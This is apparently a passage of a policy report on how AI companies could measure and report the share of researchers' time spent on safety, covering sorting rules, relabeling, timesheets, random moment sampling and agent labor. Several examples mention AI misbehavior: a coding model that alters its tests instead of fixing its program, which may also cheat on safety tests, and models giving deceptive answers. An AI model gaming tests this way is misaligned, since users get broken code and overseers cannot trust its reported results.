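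Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. Suppose one spends 30 hours tracing a model's deceptive answers to faulty training data. A colleague then spends 10 hours removing the data, and the next model is also better at arithmetic. The 30 hours were intended as alignment work but also improved the product. Counting them as product work because of the arithmetic would be harsh, but the company would have a reason to fund similar research even if it didn't care about deception.

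Misuse filters block harmful requests, such as those for help making a weapon. They protect the public without changing what the underlying model can do, and Dean and Larsen put them in a separate category from capabilities research and other research. A company's ability to sell a new model can also depend on its filters. Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters improve, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), so an engineer who improves those filters is also working toward a product launch. A day the same engineer spends stopping the filters from blocking biology students' homework mostly benefits customers.

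Fixing reward hacking, in which a model games its grading, may be the task most evenly shared among the three categories. A coding model, for example, might alter the tests that check its program instead of fixing the program. Chan and colleagues include reward hacking among misaligned behaviors, and a model that does it might also cheat on a safety test. But broken code that passes its tests is also a defective product for the customer, and any competent developer would want to fix it.

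### Sorting rules and relabeling

If an engineer on a product team spends 40 hours stopping a coding model from altering its tests, whether those hours count as alignment, evaluation or product work depends on the company's sorting rule.

| Sorting rule | Label for the 40 hours | Easy way to raise the safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Product | Move or rename a team |
| Stated purpose | Safety, if the engineer gives that reason | Give a safety reason for everything |
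| Use of the results | Both, if the fix goes into a safety report and a model on sale | Find one safety use for each result |
| Whether the work needed a safety motive | Product, if customers had already complained | Assert that nobody would have done it otherwise |

Sorting by team is easiest, because the personnel department already knows who works where. Chan and colleagues suggest breaking down researcher headcount this way, for example by separating trust and safety staff from the team that does pre-training, the first stage of building a model. But if a company with 400 researchers moves a 30-person group that works on instruction following under its head of safety, the share of its researchers counted as safety staff rises by 7.5 percentage points even though nobody's work has changed.

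Sorting work by its stated purpose identifies the safety work that product engineers do, which sorting by team misses. But an engineer with two reasons for a project can truthfully give either one, and may soon learn which one the company prefers. Westover and Sheffield want a definition of capabilities work to hold up even when companies "adjust or reframe their activities." A rule that accepts the researcher's own reason would fail that test. Recording the purpose in writing before a project starts, as a grant proposal does, would help somewhat, because the company couldn't choose the reason after seeing the results.

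The use of a result is harder to invent, since release notes and safety reports record it, but it may become clear only much later. If a product team adopts an interpretability method a year after its invention, the company would have to revise a safety share it has already published. Successful alignment methods also end up in products, so sorting strictly by use would relabel the research behind them as product work and leave mostly failures counted as safety work.

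The last rule comes closest to what many readers want to know, which is how much a company does because of its concern for safety. Nobody can observe this directly. The programmers in METR's trial badly misjudged how long their tasks would have taken under different conditions, and it is harder for a manager to estimate what the company would do without its safety concerns. There is some indirect evidence. If competitors that say little about safety do the same work, it is probably profitable. The safety motive is more believable if the company continued the work even though the work delayed a launch.

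Dean and Larsen's rule counts mixed work as capabilities, whatever the motive. Applied to staff time, it would exclude the engineer's 40 hours from safety. Someone still has to judge the work's effects, though, and Dean and Larsen warn that companies could misclassify work without any open deception. A team that wants its project to count as safety may not look very hard for commercial benefits.

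One proposal is for a company to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it has labeled as something other than capabilities work. A company could do the same for staff time by choosing safety projects with probability proportional to their hours. If mislabeled projects took up 20 percent of those hours, a sample of 30 would almost certainly include at least one. If they took up 5 percent, the sample would miss all of them about one time in five. Readers would also have to recognize a mislabeled project from the company's own description.

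*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, goes further by proposing that companies publish the code and results of the research they count toward a minimum for safety, with some exceptions. A company that passed off capabilities research as safety research would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. The rule could also cover hours if a company counted only time spent on work whose results it published.

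This makes relabeling less attractive without anyone having to define safety exactly. But AI Futures Project concedes that researchers might avoid using the company's production code because publication would reveal it, and so do less useful safety work. It proposes an alternative in which outside auditors confirm that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company's best models would gain from it. This protects the company's secrets, but it requires auditors to judge what counts as safety research, which publication was meant to avoid.

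### Whether safety and capability research can be separated

Some company policies already assume that people can separate safety work from capabilities research. In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, so someone at Anthropic has to decide which projects must wait. The September essay argued for slowing capability advances "so that risk prevention has time to keep up," which assumes that the two can proceed at different speeds.

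In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, similarly distinguishes safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. The first two roughly match alignment and evaluation. Restraint would hardly appear in a record of hours, because a decision not to train a model may take one meeting, even if it does more for safety than a year of research. Carlsmith defines safety progress as the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. This keeps it distinct from capability work, although each advance in safety may make further capability work easier to justify.

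Ren and colleagues also think that separation is possible, but only with measurement. They scored 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and combined each model's results into one capability score. They then checked how closely the models' rankings on supposed safety tests followed that score. The correlation, where 1 means that the rankings match perfectly, was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that AI models grade, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers. The general ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, as measures of alignment, were hard to distinguish from tests of ability.

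The finding is a good reason to distrust a company that cites higher scores on such tests as safety progress, but it is weaker evidence about how researchers spend their time. Both tests measure which answers people like, and a model could learn to refuse dangerous orders without its score changing much. A correlation across models also doesn't show what a particular researcher's work contributed. Ren and colleagues say that some research has made models more robust without necessarily making them more capable, so they don't regard all safety work as mislabeled product work.

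They also found it difficult to predict which safety tests would be independent of general ability, and concluded that intuitive arguments are a poor guide. This finding is more of a problem for timesheet designers, because a researcher choosing between "alignment" and "shared-purpose" has little except intuition to go on.

AI Futures Project is more pessimistic. It expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and thinks a regulator would find it very difficult to separate the two, both because the company knows more about its own work and because the cases are ambiguous. Gan also says the two are hard to tell apart, and that legitimate safety research can advance capabilities.

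Westover and Sheffield accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification, but they think a rule can be usable if it errs toward counting harmless work as capabilities rather than missing capabilities work. They note that calling everything an AI company does "capabilities" would be simple and impossible to game, but they reject this option partly because it would leave companies no room to spend the remaining resources on safety.

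Their rule is meant to support a policy of slowing AI progress, so it can't by itself determine what share of researchers' time goes to safety. They exclude both narrow safety work and some narrow product development from capabilities, so designing a better menu for a chat app might be neither capabilities research nor safety work. A company that reported everything outside capabilities as safety would include that design work.

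IFP, a US think tank, would instead identify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks. Once an activity passed a set threshold, policy would encourage companies to move computing power and talent to other work, which could include making automated research safer, making society more resilient, or building new AI applications. Moving an engineer from risky research to a tax-preparation app would therefore count as a success, even though the engineer's hours would be product work.

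These positions are closer than they seem, because nearly everyone could agree that a study of whether models sabotage their users is safety work and that a faster checkout page is not. The disagreement is over how much work falls in between, and nobody appears to have counted the hours. AI Futures Project's "most" is a judgment, though a plausible one for research on training methods. If companies recorded shared-purpose work separately, outsiders could start to check that judgment.

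### Three safety shares from one record

Suppose a company's researchers keep perfectly accurate records, and a typical 100 hours looks like this:

| Kind of work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Alignment only | 12 |
| Evaluation | 10 |
| Shared-purpose | 18 |
| Product only | 60 |
| Total | 100 |

A critic who thinks evaluation measures danger without reducing it could leave it out and say that the company spends 12 percent of its research time on safety. A regulator who relies on evaluations to decide whether a model is fit for release might count them and say 22 percent. The company's press office could also add the shared-purpose work, all of which does serve safety, and say 40 percent, which is as arithmetically correct as the other two figures.

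The gap of 28 percentage points does not come from bad memory or rounding, and better recording tools or a larger sample of researchers can't reduce it. If the company had promised to spend 25 percent of its research time on safety, it could claim to have easily beaten the target while the regulator concluded that it had missed it.

One tempting solution is to credit part of the shared-purpose time to safety. With alignment and evaluation both included, the formula is:

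safety share = 22 + 18 × fraction credited to safety

Crediting half of the shared-purpose hours gives 31 percent. But the records support a half no better than a quarter or three-quarters, and the even split among grants at Harvard's public health school shows that a convenient fraction can stay in use despite attempts to check it. Federal rules already excuse universities from precisely dividing work that is inextricably intermingled. AI companies have just as good a reason not to divide shared-purpose hours, so they should report those hours as shared.

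The company could publish all four lines of the table and summarize them as "22 to 40 percent, of which 12 points are alignment alone." The lower figure excludes all shared-purpose work, which the upper figure includes in full. Because the two figures measure different things, the range is not a statistical margin of error with a true value somewhere between them.

A range also reveals some kinds of relabeling. In each row below, the company changes the labels but its researchers' work stays the same.

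| Change of label | Lower figure | Upper figure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 40% |
| 10 product hours become shared-purpose | 22% | 50% |
| 8 shared-purpose hours become alignment only | 30% | 40% |
| 5 product hours become evaluation | 27% | 45% |

If only the upper figure rises, readers have reason to ask what the company has added to the shared-purpose category. If only the lower figure rises, some shared-purpose work is probably now being counted as alignment or evaluation, a change that a single figure of 40 percent would not show. Real changes in the work can produce the same patterns, so the figures can't prove that a company has relabeled anything, but they do indicate which categories to check.

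The shared-purpose line needs a list of major tasks and the hours spent on each. Without one, it could become as hard to check as the "all other activities" line on Riverside's effort reports. The list would also let readers decide for themselves which tasks count as safety work. Someone who regards reward hacking as a safety problem and instruction following as a product feature could add only the reward hacking hours to the lower figure.

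A range may be too wide to be useful. If AI Futures Project is right that most research is mixed, a company might spend 5 of every 100 hours on alignment, 5 on evaluation, 70 on shared-purpose work and 20 on product. Its range for safety work would be 10 to 80 percent, which couldn't settle many arguments. The company would need the task list more than the summary, but a precise single figure would be even more misleading.

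The other weakness of a range is that people may quote only the top figure. A company that publishes "22 to 40 percent" can advertise "up to 40 percent," and journalists may repeat it. The 40 could even look more credible because it comes from an official report. But a company that publishes only one number can already choose 40, and then readers have no lower estimate to compare it with.

Companies could limit the problem by using the lower figure whenever they have room for only one. This would give them more reason to relabel shared-purpose work as alignment, because relabeling 8 hours would then raise the headline figure from 22 to 30 percent. It would also understate the efforts of a company that builds safety into its ordinary training instead of giving it to a separate team. A company that makes a promise about safety time should therefore say which figure it means and fix the sorting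 rule before the period begins. If it promises a lower figure of at least 25 percent, with work on reward hacking counted as shared-purpose, it can't later meet that target by reclassifying the work as alignment.

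## Ways of recording researchers' hours

Once a company has settled its categories, it has to find out how much time researchers spend on each. The main methods make very different demands on researchers. This table applies six of them to the invented company with 400 researchers.

| Method | What researchers do | What the company gets | Researchers' time per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team assignment | Nothing | Headcount by team | None |
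| Timesheets | Record hours every day or week | Hours per person and project | About 1,000 hours |
| Periodic survey | Estimate percentages for a recent period | Percentages per person | About 70 hours |
| Random moment sampling | Say what they are doing when asked | An average for the whole group | About 30 hours |
| Automated tracking | Let software watch their screens | Hours per person and activity | Little, after setup |
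| Checks against other records | Explain discrepancies | Evidence about another method's figures | About 25 hours |

The timesheet figure assumes 60 working days at two and a half minutes a day, which is about what the programmers in Perry's study needed for their diaries. The others assume ten minutes for a survey, one minute for a random-moment question, and half an hour for each of 50 checks. Even 1,000 hours is only about half a percent of what 400 people work in a quarter, so researchers may lose patience with a method before the company finds it too expensive.

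### Team assignment

Headcount by team is the easiest record to produce. It is one of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026 for tracking the automation of AI research. They note that outsiders can gather some of this information from public sources such as LinkedIn.

Their count of researchers leaves out people who build products on top of existing AI systems, along with business, marketing and legal staff. That makes sense for measuring automation, but it can greatly change the share of staff who work on safety. If a company has 60 safety researchers among 400 researchers, the share is 15 percent. If it also counts its 600 product engineers, the share falls to 6 percent. A company can therefore raise its share by counting fewer kinds of staff, without moving anyone between teams.

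A company could correct for the work that teams do outside their own area by asking a random sample of each team's members how they spend their time. Suppose the 80 members of a safety team spend 60 percent of their time on safety, and the other 320 researchers spend 5 percent. Safety's share of research time is then 16 percent, compared with 20 percent based on the organization chart. The correction also reduces the incentive to rename a product team as a safety team, because the company would still count how the team actually splits its time.

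### Timesheets and the EU's research grants

A researcher who fills in a timesheet every day has little time to forget what they worked on. The European Union's research grants have relied on time records for years. Under Horizon 2020, the EU's research program for 2014 to 2020, an institution calculated an hourly rate for each researcher and multiplied it by the hours spent on the project. Its successor, Horizon Europe, uses daily rates and days worked, a change meant to simplify the calculation.

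The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, examined 99 research payments for its report on 2024 and found quantifiable errors in 26. Personnel costs were wrong in 24 of the 99, according to *European Court of Auditors Has Published Its Annual Report* (2025), a summary by Ufuk Avrupa, Turkey's contact point for Horizon Europe. The auditors found no significant difference between Horizon Europe, which has simplified rules, and the program before it. In five of the 34 Horizon Europe projects, institutions still used the hourly method or misapplied the daily one, and three claimed the wrong amount as a result. In four projects in the sample, the cost of researchers on loan from another institution was wrong. Some institutions charged estimated costs instead of actual ones, or charged project days when the researcher was absent.

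Suppose a researcher costs €86,000 a year and the daily rate assumes 215 working days, so each day costs €400. If the timesheet shows five project days in a week when the researcher took two days off, the grant pays €800 too much. An auditor can catch this by comparing the timesheet with the leave records. It is much harder to catch a researcher who was at work all five days but spent two on something else.

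The 24 errors in 99 payments therefore don't measure how accurate timesheets are. Many of the errors were in the cost of a day's work, which an AI developer that only wants percentages never has to calculate. The errors were also smaller than their number suggests. For the wider budget area that includes research, transport and space, the Court estimated that errors affected 3.2 percent of spending (range 1.4 to 5.0 percent).

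The EU is trying to make much of this recordkeeping unnecessary by using lump-sum grants. Experts review the cost estimates before a project begins, and the European Commission then pays a fixed amount for each completed package of work, whatever it cost. Lump sums made up about 15 percent of the grants signed in 2024, and the Commission wants them to cover at least half of the Horizon Europe budget for calls for proposals by 2027.

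Paying for results has its own weakness, since people can change the targets. The EU's pandemic recovery fund pays governments for reaching milestones instead of reimbursing their costs. Apelblat (2026) reports in *The devil in the details* that auditors reviewing 2025 spending found payment requests in which the targets had changed without explanation. An AI developer that promised a set of safety studies instead of a share of hours could likewise change which studies it had promised, unless it published the list beforehand.

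Timesheets are easy to manipulate. A researcher who fills in the whole week on Friday afternoon can make the hours match the plan, and a manager can tell people which project to record their hours under. Software can at least record when someone made each entry, so a checker could identify people who fill in a whole month at once.

### Periodic surveys and the UK's costing system

UK universities periodically survey academics as part of the Transparent Approach to Costing (TRAC), a system they developed to work out the full cost of teaching and research. Academics report the percentages of their time that went to teaching, research, other activities such as consultancy, and support work such as administration. The university uses these percentages to divide up its salary costs. It doesn't have to survey every academic every year, so old answers can still affect how it divides this year's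 costs.

TRAC mainly produces averages for departments and whole universities, so individual errors matter less than they would on a bill for one professor's time.

Chan and colleagues expect the main difficulty with surveys at AI companies to be keeping response rates up and avoiding survey fatigue. They suggest questions about AI's effect on productivity, such as how many hours a week AI tools save on a task. The programmers in METR's study were bad at that kind of estimate, so a question about what someone did last week would be more reliable.

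A company that asks only once a quarter can choose a flattering week, such as the one just after its safety tests for a new release. A company with about 400 researchers could prevent this by surveying about 31 of them each week about the week just ended, so that each researcher answers once in a 13-week quarter and the answers cover every week. The US grant rule permits state governments to use a similar method, which the eCFR lists as "rolling" time studies. If the share of time that researchers spend on safety in a week has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average of 400 answers has a 95 percent margin of error of about 3 points, not counting any bias the answers share.

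### Random moment sampling

Random moment sampling relies even less on memory. Researchers receive a message at a random moment, such as 2:40 on a Tuesday afternoon, and reply with what they are doing. If 20 percent of the replies describe safety work, the company estimates that 20 percent of its researchers' time goes to safety. Each person's few replies reveal little about how that person spent the quarter, which helps protect privacy but makes the method useless for billing an individual's salary.

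The federal grant rule sets three statistical standards for the state, local and tribal governments that use this method. The sample must be drawn from all the employees whose pay will be allocated using the results, with some exceptions for supervisors and support staff. It must cover the entire period, and the results must be statistically valid and applied to the period sampled.

States use the method heavily for Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes or disabilities. Medicaid pays for some health services in schools, such as speech therapy for disabled children, and for related administration. School employees also do a lot of work that Medicaid doesn't cover, so each state needs to know how they divide their time.

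A contractor usually runs the study. Every quarter, school districts send the contractor a list of participating employees, and it uses their calendars to work out which moments are available. It then pairs randomly chosen moments with randomly chosen employees. Each employee answers questions about what they were doing at that moment, and the contractor codes the answers. The percentage of answers under each code determines how much of the salary bill the state can claim.

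### How many answers are enough

If each answer is either "safety" or "not safety" and *n* answers are independent, the 95 percent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here *p* is the share of answers that are "safety." Suppose the company collects 1,600 answers in a quarter, an average of four per researcher, and 20 percent are "safety." Then p(1 − p) is 0.16. Dividing by 1,600 gives 0.0001, whose square root is 0.01, so the margin is 1.96 percentage points. With 400 answers, the margin would be 3.9 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

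The formula is right for the Medicaid procedure, which picks a new random person for each moment. If the company instead asks each person a fixed number of times, the margin of error depends on how the work is spread among them.

| How the company picks 1,600 moments | How the work is divided | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A random researcher each time | Any division | 2.0 points |
| Four for each of its 400 researchers | Everyone spends 20% on safety | 2.0 points |
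| Four for each of its 400 researchers | 80 people do only safety work, 320 do none | 0 |
| Four for each of 400 people picked from a much larger staff | A fifth do only safety work, the rest do none | 3.9 points |

In the third row, the company has asked all 80 specialists and all 320 others, so chance can't affect the result. In the last row, the company may by chance have picked too many specialists. Each specialist gives the same answer four times, so 1,600 answers contain no more information than 400.

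Real researchers fall somewhere in between. When a company asks only a small sample of its staff, the usual correction multiplies the margin of error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where *m* is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers. With four answers and a correlation of 0.5, the margin grows from 2.0 to 3.1 points. A company should therefore ask all its researchers if it can, even if it asks each of them less often.

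### Unanswered requests

Unanswered requests can create more uncertainty than chance error. Suppose the company sends 1,600 requests, 15 percent go unanswered, and 20 percent of the answers are "safety." Those answers make up 17 percent of all requests (0.85 × 20). The true share of sampled moments spent on safety is therefore between 17 percent, if none of the unanswered requests arrived during safety work, and 32 percent, if all of them did. Chance error widens the range to roughly 15 to 34 percent.

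The extremes are unlikely, but the company can't assume that researchers who don't answer resemble those who do. People rushing to finish safety tests before a release may ignore messages, and so may people fixing a product that has just failed. Sending more requests doesn't narrow the range. With 1,883 requests, the company would get its 1,600 answers and the formula would again give a margin of 2 points, but the missing answers would still leave a range of 17 to 32 percent.

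Missouri made this mistake with Medicaid when it sent extra requests to guarantee a minimum number of answers and then left the unanswered ones out of its results. Arizona improperly discarded some of the answers it had received. In its 2018 report *Vulnerabilities Exist in State Agencies' Use of Random Moment Sampling*, the federal health department's inspector general (HHS-OIG) attributed $24.5 million in improper payments to these two practices. Under federal guidance on school administration, states should count every unanswered request as work that Medicaid doesn't cover, unless they get approval for another method. An AI company that followed the same principle would report 17 percent, a cautious figure that would give it a reason to follow up on missing answers.

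A better remedy is to follow up on a random subset of the unanswered requests. The company in the example has 240. Suppose an interviewer contacts 60 of those researchers the next day and finds that 24, or 40 percent, had been doing safety work. The estimate becomes 17 + 0.15 × 40, or 23 percent, with a margin of about 2.6 points. The researchers have to remember one moment from the day before, which is far easier than remembering a whole quarter.

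### What went wrong in Medicaid

HHS-OIG's 2018 report summarized audits covering about $1.28 billion in ten states. The states had improperly claimed $435.4 million of this, but HHS-OIG attributed only $57.4 million to the way they sampled. Another $221.6 million was for costs that were not allowable or lacked support, including the salaries of New Jersey special education teachers who had provided no health services. A further $150.2 million came from three states that hadn't properly submitted the plans describing their sampling methods.

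The $57.4 million probably understates the sampling problems. All ten states had them, but the auditors could quantify them in dollars in only five. Where a state had also failed to submit its plan properly, the auditors attributed the whole amount to that failure.

Some of the failures would be easy to repeat at an AI company:

- Mississippi school employees submitted answers for moments that fell on Thanksgiving and Christmas.
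- Four states had lists of participants with duplicate names in them.
- Four states left out some of their employees' working hours.
- In Kansas, 2,441 of 9,000 moments in one study went to people providing a service that the state's Medicaid plan no longer covered.
- Some Missouri employees described their general duties instead of what they were doing at the chosen moment.

The holiday answers suggest that some people reply with what they usually do. A company could test for this by asking about a few moments when its leave records show the researcher was away. Anyone who reports working at those moments probably isn't reading the question.

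Working hours would be a harder problem. A school has a timetable, but an AI researcher may work until midnight before a launch and take the next morning off. Sampling only from nine to five would miss the evening work. The company could sample all 168 hours of the week and accept "not working" as an answer, but someone with a 50-hour week would give that answer to about 70 percent of the requests. The company would then need about 5,400 requests to get 1,600 answers about work. Letting people answer night-time requests the next morning would make this more bearable.

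Seven states couldn't show how they had chosen their samples. Software picks random moments by starting from a "seed number," and anyone with the same number, staff list and program can reproduce the selection. Six of these states either hadn't kept the seeds or had used software that didn't use them. A company that doesn't have to show how it chose its sample could draw many and use the one it likes best. If a fifth of its researchers were on the safety team and it drew 20 samples of 1,600 moments, the sample with the most safety staff would typically overstate their share by nearly 2 percentage points. Giving an outsider the staff list and the seed before the quarter starts would prevent this.

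Answers can also be miscoded. In Texas, auditors found coding errors in 274 of 3,161 items, or about 9 percent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Texas improperly billed Medicaid $18.9M for school health services*. The auditors disallowed $18.9 million, about 5 percent of the $390 million the state had received.

HHS-OIG has since audited more states that use contractors. It found that Pennsylvania had improperly claimed $551.4 million of about $590 million, The HIPAA Journal reports. Auditors can disallow a payment over missing documents even if the employee did the work, so this total doesn't measure the sampling method's error rate.

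### Automated tracking

Chan and colleagues propose using an AI system to record how researchers spend their time. The system would classify a researcher's activity based on what is on their screen. This is Metric 8 in their list, which they nickname "AI-powered Toggl" after a commercial time tracker. The categories include ordinary research activities, such as writing code, designing experiments, reading papers and attending meetings, as well as work with AI, such as directing a coding assistant or reviewing its output.

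None of these categories separates safety from product work. An engineer debugging a safety test and one debugging a shopping feature would both be recorded as "writing and debugging code." To measure the share of time spent on safety, a company would have to link each activity to a project and classify each project as safety or product work, which would raise all the difficulties of relabeling again.

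The proposal would report the median and mean percentage of time spent on each activity. The median would be misleading for safety. If 80 of 400 researchers work only on safety and the rest never do, the median is 0 percent, while the mean is 20 percent. The mean can also differ from safety's share of total hours. If one researcher spends half of a 60-hour week on safety and another spends none of a 30-hour week on it, the mean of their percentages is 25 percent, but together they spent 30 of their 90 hours on safety, or 33 percent.

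Tracking software doesn't depend on researchers' memory of earlier months, and it can record short tasks that people leave out. But Chan and colleagues point out that it would miss work outside software applications, such as thinking about a problem away from the office. Pauses are also a problem, as in the keystroke study of programming students. METR didn't need software to classify the screen recordings in its trial, because each programmer had already identified the tasks.

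Classification errors don't shrink as the software collects more data. Suppose the true safety share is 20 percent, and the software recognizes 90 percent of safety time but also labels 5 percent of other time as safety. It reports 18 points of real safety work plus 4 points of mislabeled work, or 22 percent. If the company has measured these two error rates by having people check a sample, it can work backward:

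true share = (reported share − 5%) / (90% − 5%)

This correction turns 22 percent back into 20, but it fails if the error rates change, for instance because teams start putting "safety" in the names of their documents. Researchers could also leave a safety paper open while they do something else.

Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as moderate. Someone still has to build the software and address the privacy concerns that tracking could raise among employees. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that continuous monitoring is "not practical or socially acceptable for humans," which is a good argument against tracking every researcher all day. Detailed results could also reveal a company's strategy, so Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive metrics only with selected outsiders, such as auditors or key government officials.

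A company could reduce the intrusion by having the software classify activity on the researcher's own computer, send only daily totals and delete the images, but then an auditor who doubted the totals would have nothing to examine. Letting researchers correct the labels would feel fairer and catch some mistakes, though they could also skew the labels toward the answer their employer wants. Tracking volunteers for two weeks a quarter would be a reasonable compromise if the company takes into account that they may not be typical.

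### Checks against calendars, documents and code

Researchers leave traces of their work in calendars, shared documents and code repositories, but these rarely show how long something took. A time-stamped code change may have taken ten minutes or three days, and a calendar can contain meetings that nobody attended. These traces are therefore more useful for checking another record of hours than for replacing it.

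HHS-OIG's Medicaid auditors took a sample of the random moments in Kansas, Massachusetts and Texas and looked for medical records to support what the employees had said. The states couldn't provide records for a significant percentage of the answers, so the auditors couldn't tell whether the employees had actually delivered the services they reported.

An AI company could sample 50 timesheet entries or random-moment answers each quarter and look for a matching document, meeting or code change. If it found support for all 50, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 6 percent of all the entries lack such support. Missing support shouldn't count as proof that an entry is false, because some good research, such as thinking at a whiteboard, may leave no record. A contradiction, such as eight hours of safety work reported on a day of back-to-back product meetings, is much stronger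 evidence.

Anthropic's list of development tasks for July 2026 shows that an AI developer can collect traces on a large scale. The company could use the list to study hours by asking a random sample of the people involved how long their tasks took. Anyone who knows about such a check can create extra safety documents in advance, so the company should choose the entries after the quarter ends and compare several kinds of trace.

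### Choosing a combination

Random moment sampling of all researchers is the best main method for a company that publishes the share of research time spent on safety. It takes little of the researchers' time, depends little on memory, and gives a margin of error that outsiders can recalculate. The company should follow up with some of the researchers who don't respond, check some of the answers against documents, and publish the response rate with the result. If it has promised a share of 25 percent, it should report a yearly figure, because combining four quarters of 1,600 answers each reduces the margin of error at that level to about 1.1 percentage points.

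An AI developer that charges a government or a foundation for particular researchers' time needs timesheets, because a company-wide average can't justify a bill for one researcher's hours. Leave records and time stamps are easy ways to check the timesheets.

Managers who only want to know roughly where people's time goes could combine headcount with the rolling weekly survey. This would show them whether the safety team is spending half its time on product launches, without requiring software on anyone's computer.

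Automated tracking is most useful for studying how research is changing. A tracker can show whether researchers write less code and spend more time reviewing what AI systems produce. Before relying on it to measure the share of time spent on safety, a company should run it alongside random moment sampling for a quarter, with the same researchers and categories, and find out why the results differ.

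## What hours leave out when AI agents do much of the research

Timesheets, surveys and random moment sampling all record what people do. By late 2026, AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps with little help) were doing a large part of the research at AI developers, and a record of human hours leaves that work out.

Effort reporting suits universities because a researcher's salary is a fair measure of the cost of their work, and the university charges for equipment and supplies separately. Hours could measure an AI developer's whole investment only if each researcher's hour came with roughly the same amount of machine labor, and at OpenAI that amount varies widely.

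### How much of the work agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November post, estimates how often agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. In October, agents working without human intervention completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Results depended heavily on the kind of task, as agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

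These are success rates on delegated tasks, so agents don't necessarily do 46 percent of OpenAI's research. The mix of tasks also changed during the year, and some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at the list prices OpenAI charges outside developers. In mid-August the figure was a little over $600, according to OpenAI's earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). Use roughly quadrupled in about two months, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Use is also very uneven. In August, a tenth of the researchers used more than $7,000 a day, and by November Udinmwen was reporting bills of up to $23,000.

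Agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, equivalent to 5.7 eight-hour workdays or almost two agents running around the clock. As recently as May, the agents' total running time had been less than the total human working time. But running time is a poor guide to output, since an agent might finish a day's work in ten minutes or spend all night on an experiment that fails.

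Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The Rundown AI notes that the estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Staff costs were already the smaller part of research spending before agent use surged. In Epoch AI's breakdown for 2025, staff made up about a quarter of combined spending on staff and research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai. At Anthropic the share was at most about 41 percent, a figure that counts every expense Epoch AI couldn't separate as staff spending. These compute figures include training and experiments, so they don't measure agents' labor.

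### Three shares from one day's work

Suppose two researchers each work eight hours a day and cost their company $2,000 a day, or $480,000 over 240 working days. One works only on safety and uses $500 of AI a day. The other works only on product and uses $4,500.

| | Safety researcher | Product researcher | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| AI use | $500 | $4,500 | 10% |
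| Staff cost plus AI use | $2,500 | $6,500 | 28% |

Someone who wants to know how much human attention safety gets should use the 50 percent figure, which is the only one of the three that an effort report could supply.

The 10 percent is safety's share of machine labor, measured by price. It would be too low if the safety researcher got the same work done with a cheaper model, or if the product researcher's agents spent half their budget on failed attempts.

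The 28 percent is safety's share of the total resources, and it suits a reader who asks what the company is spending. It is an average of the other two shares, weighted by cost:

combined share = (50% × $4,000 + 10% × $5,000) / $9,000 = 28%

The weights matter because they change quickly. If both researchers double their use of AI, the combined share falls to 21 percent. If they double it again, the share falls to 17 percent, even though the company still has one person on each kind of work and divides its AI use between them in the same proportions. At OpenAI's recent rate of growth, that would take about two months.

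The combined share also depends on how AI use is priced. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic had a gross margin of 40 percent in 2025, which suggests that each dollar of sales cost it about 60 cents in computing. At that cost, the two researchers' AI use would come to $300 and $2,700, and safety's combined share would be 33 percent. List prices are reasonable if the company could have sold the same capacity to customers, while running costs are closer to what it spent. A company should use one basis consistently, because otherwise a price cut could look like a shift toward safety.

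None of these shares includes the chips that the researchers' experiments use, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's estimate that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety.

The gap in AI use between the two researchers is invented. OpenAI's medians cover its whole research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and don't show whether safety researchers use less AI than their colleagues. Safety researchers might use less, because agents are most useful when success is easy to measure, and Chan and colleagues suggest that safety is harder to measure than capabilities. But a researcher who tests models for misbehavior could use dozens of agents to generate and grade test cases. OpenAI also expects that an automated AI researcher could work on alignment.

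### An hour spent supervising several agents

For more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. If those agents work on different projects, the researcher's time is harder to classify.

Suppose a researcher supervises four agents for an hour. One is running a safety evaluation that keeps failing, and the researcher spends 36 minutes working out why. The other three are building product features and need 24 minutes of attention between them. The safety agent costs $10 to run, and the product agents together cost $90.

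| Rule for dividing the hour | Safety | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time for each agent | 15 min | 45 min |
| In proportion to the agents' cost | 6 min | 54 min |
| By the researcher's attention | 36 min | 24 min |
| A full hour for each agent | 60 min | 180 min |

Attention is the right basis for dividing the hour in a record of human effort. Dividing it by cost mixes human and machine labor, which the company can report separately. The last rule counts one hour as four, which breaks the requirement that a person's effort add up to 100 percent.

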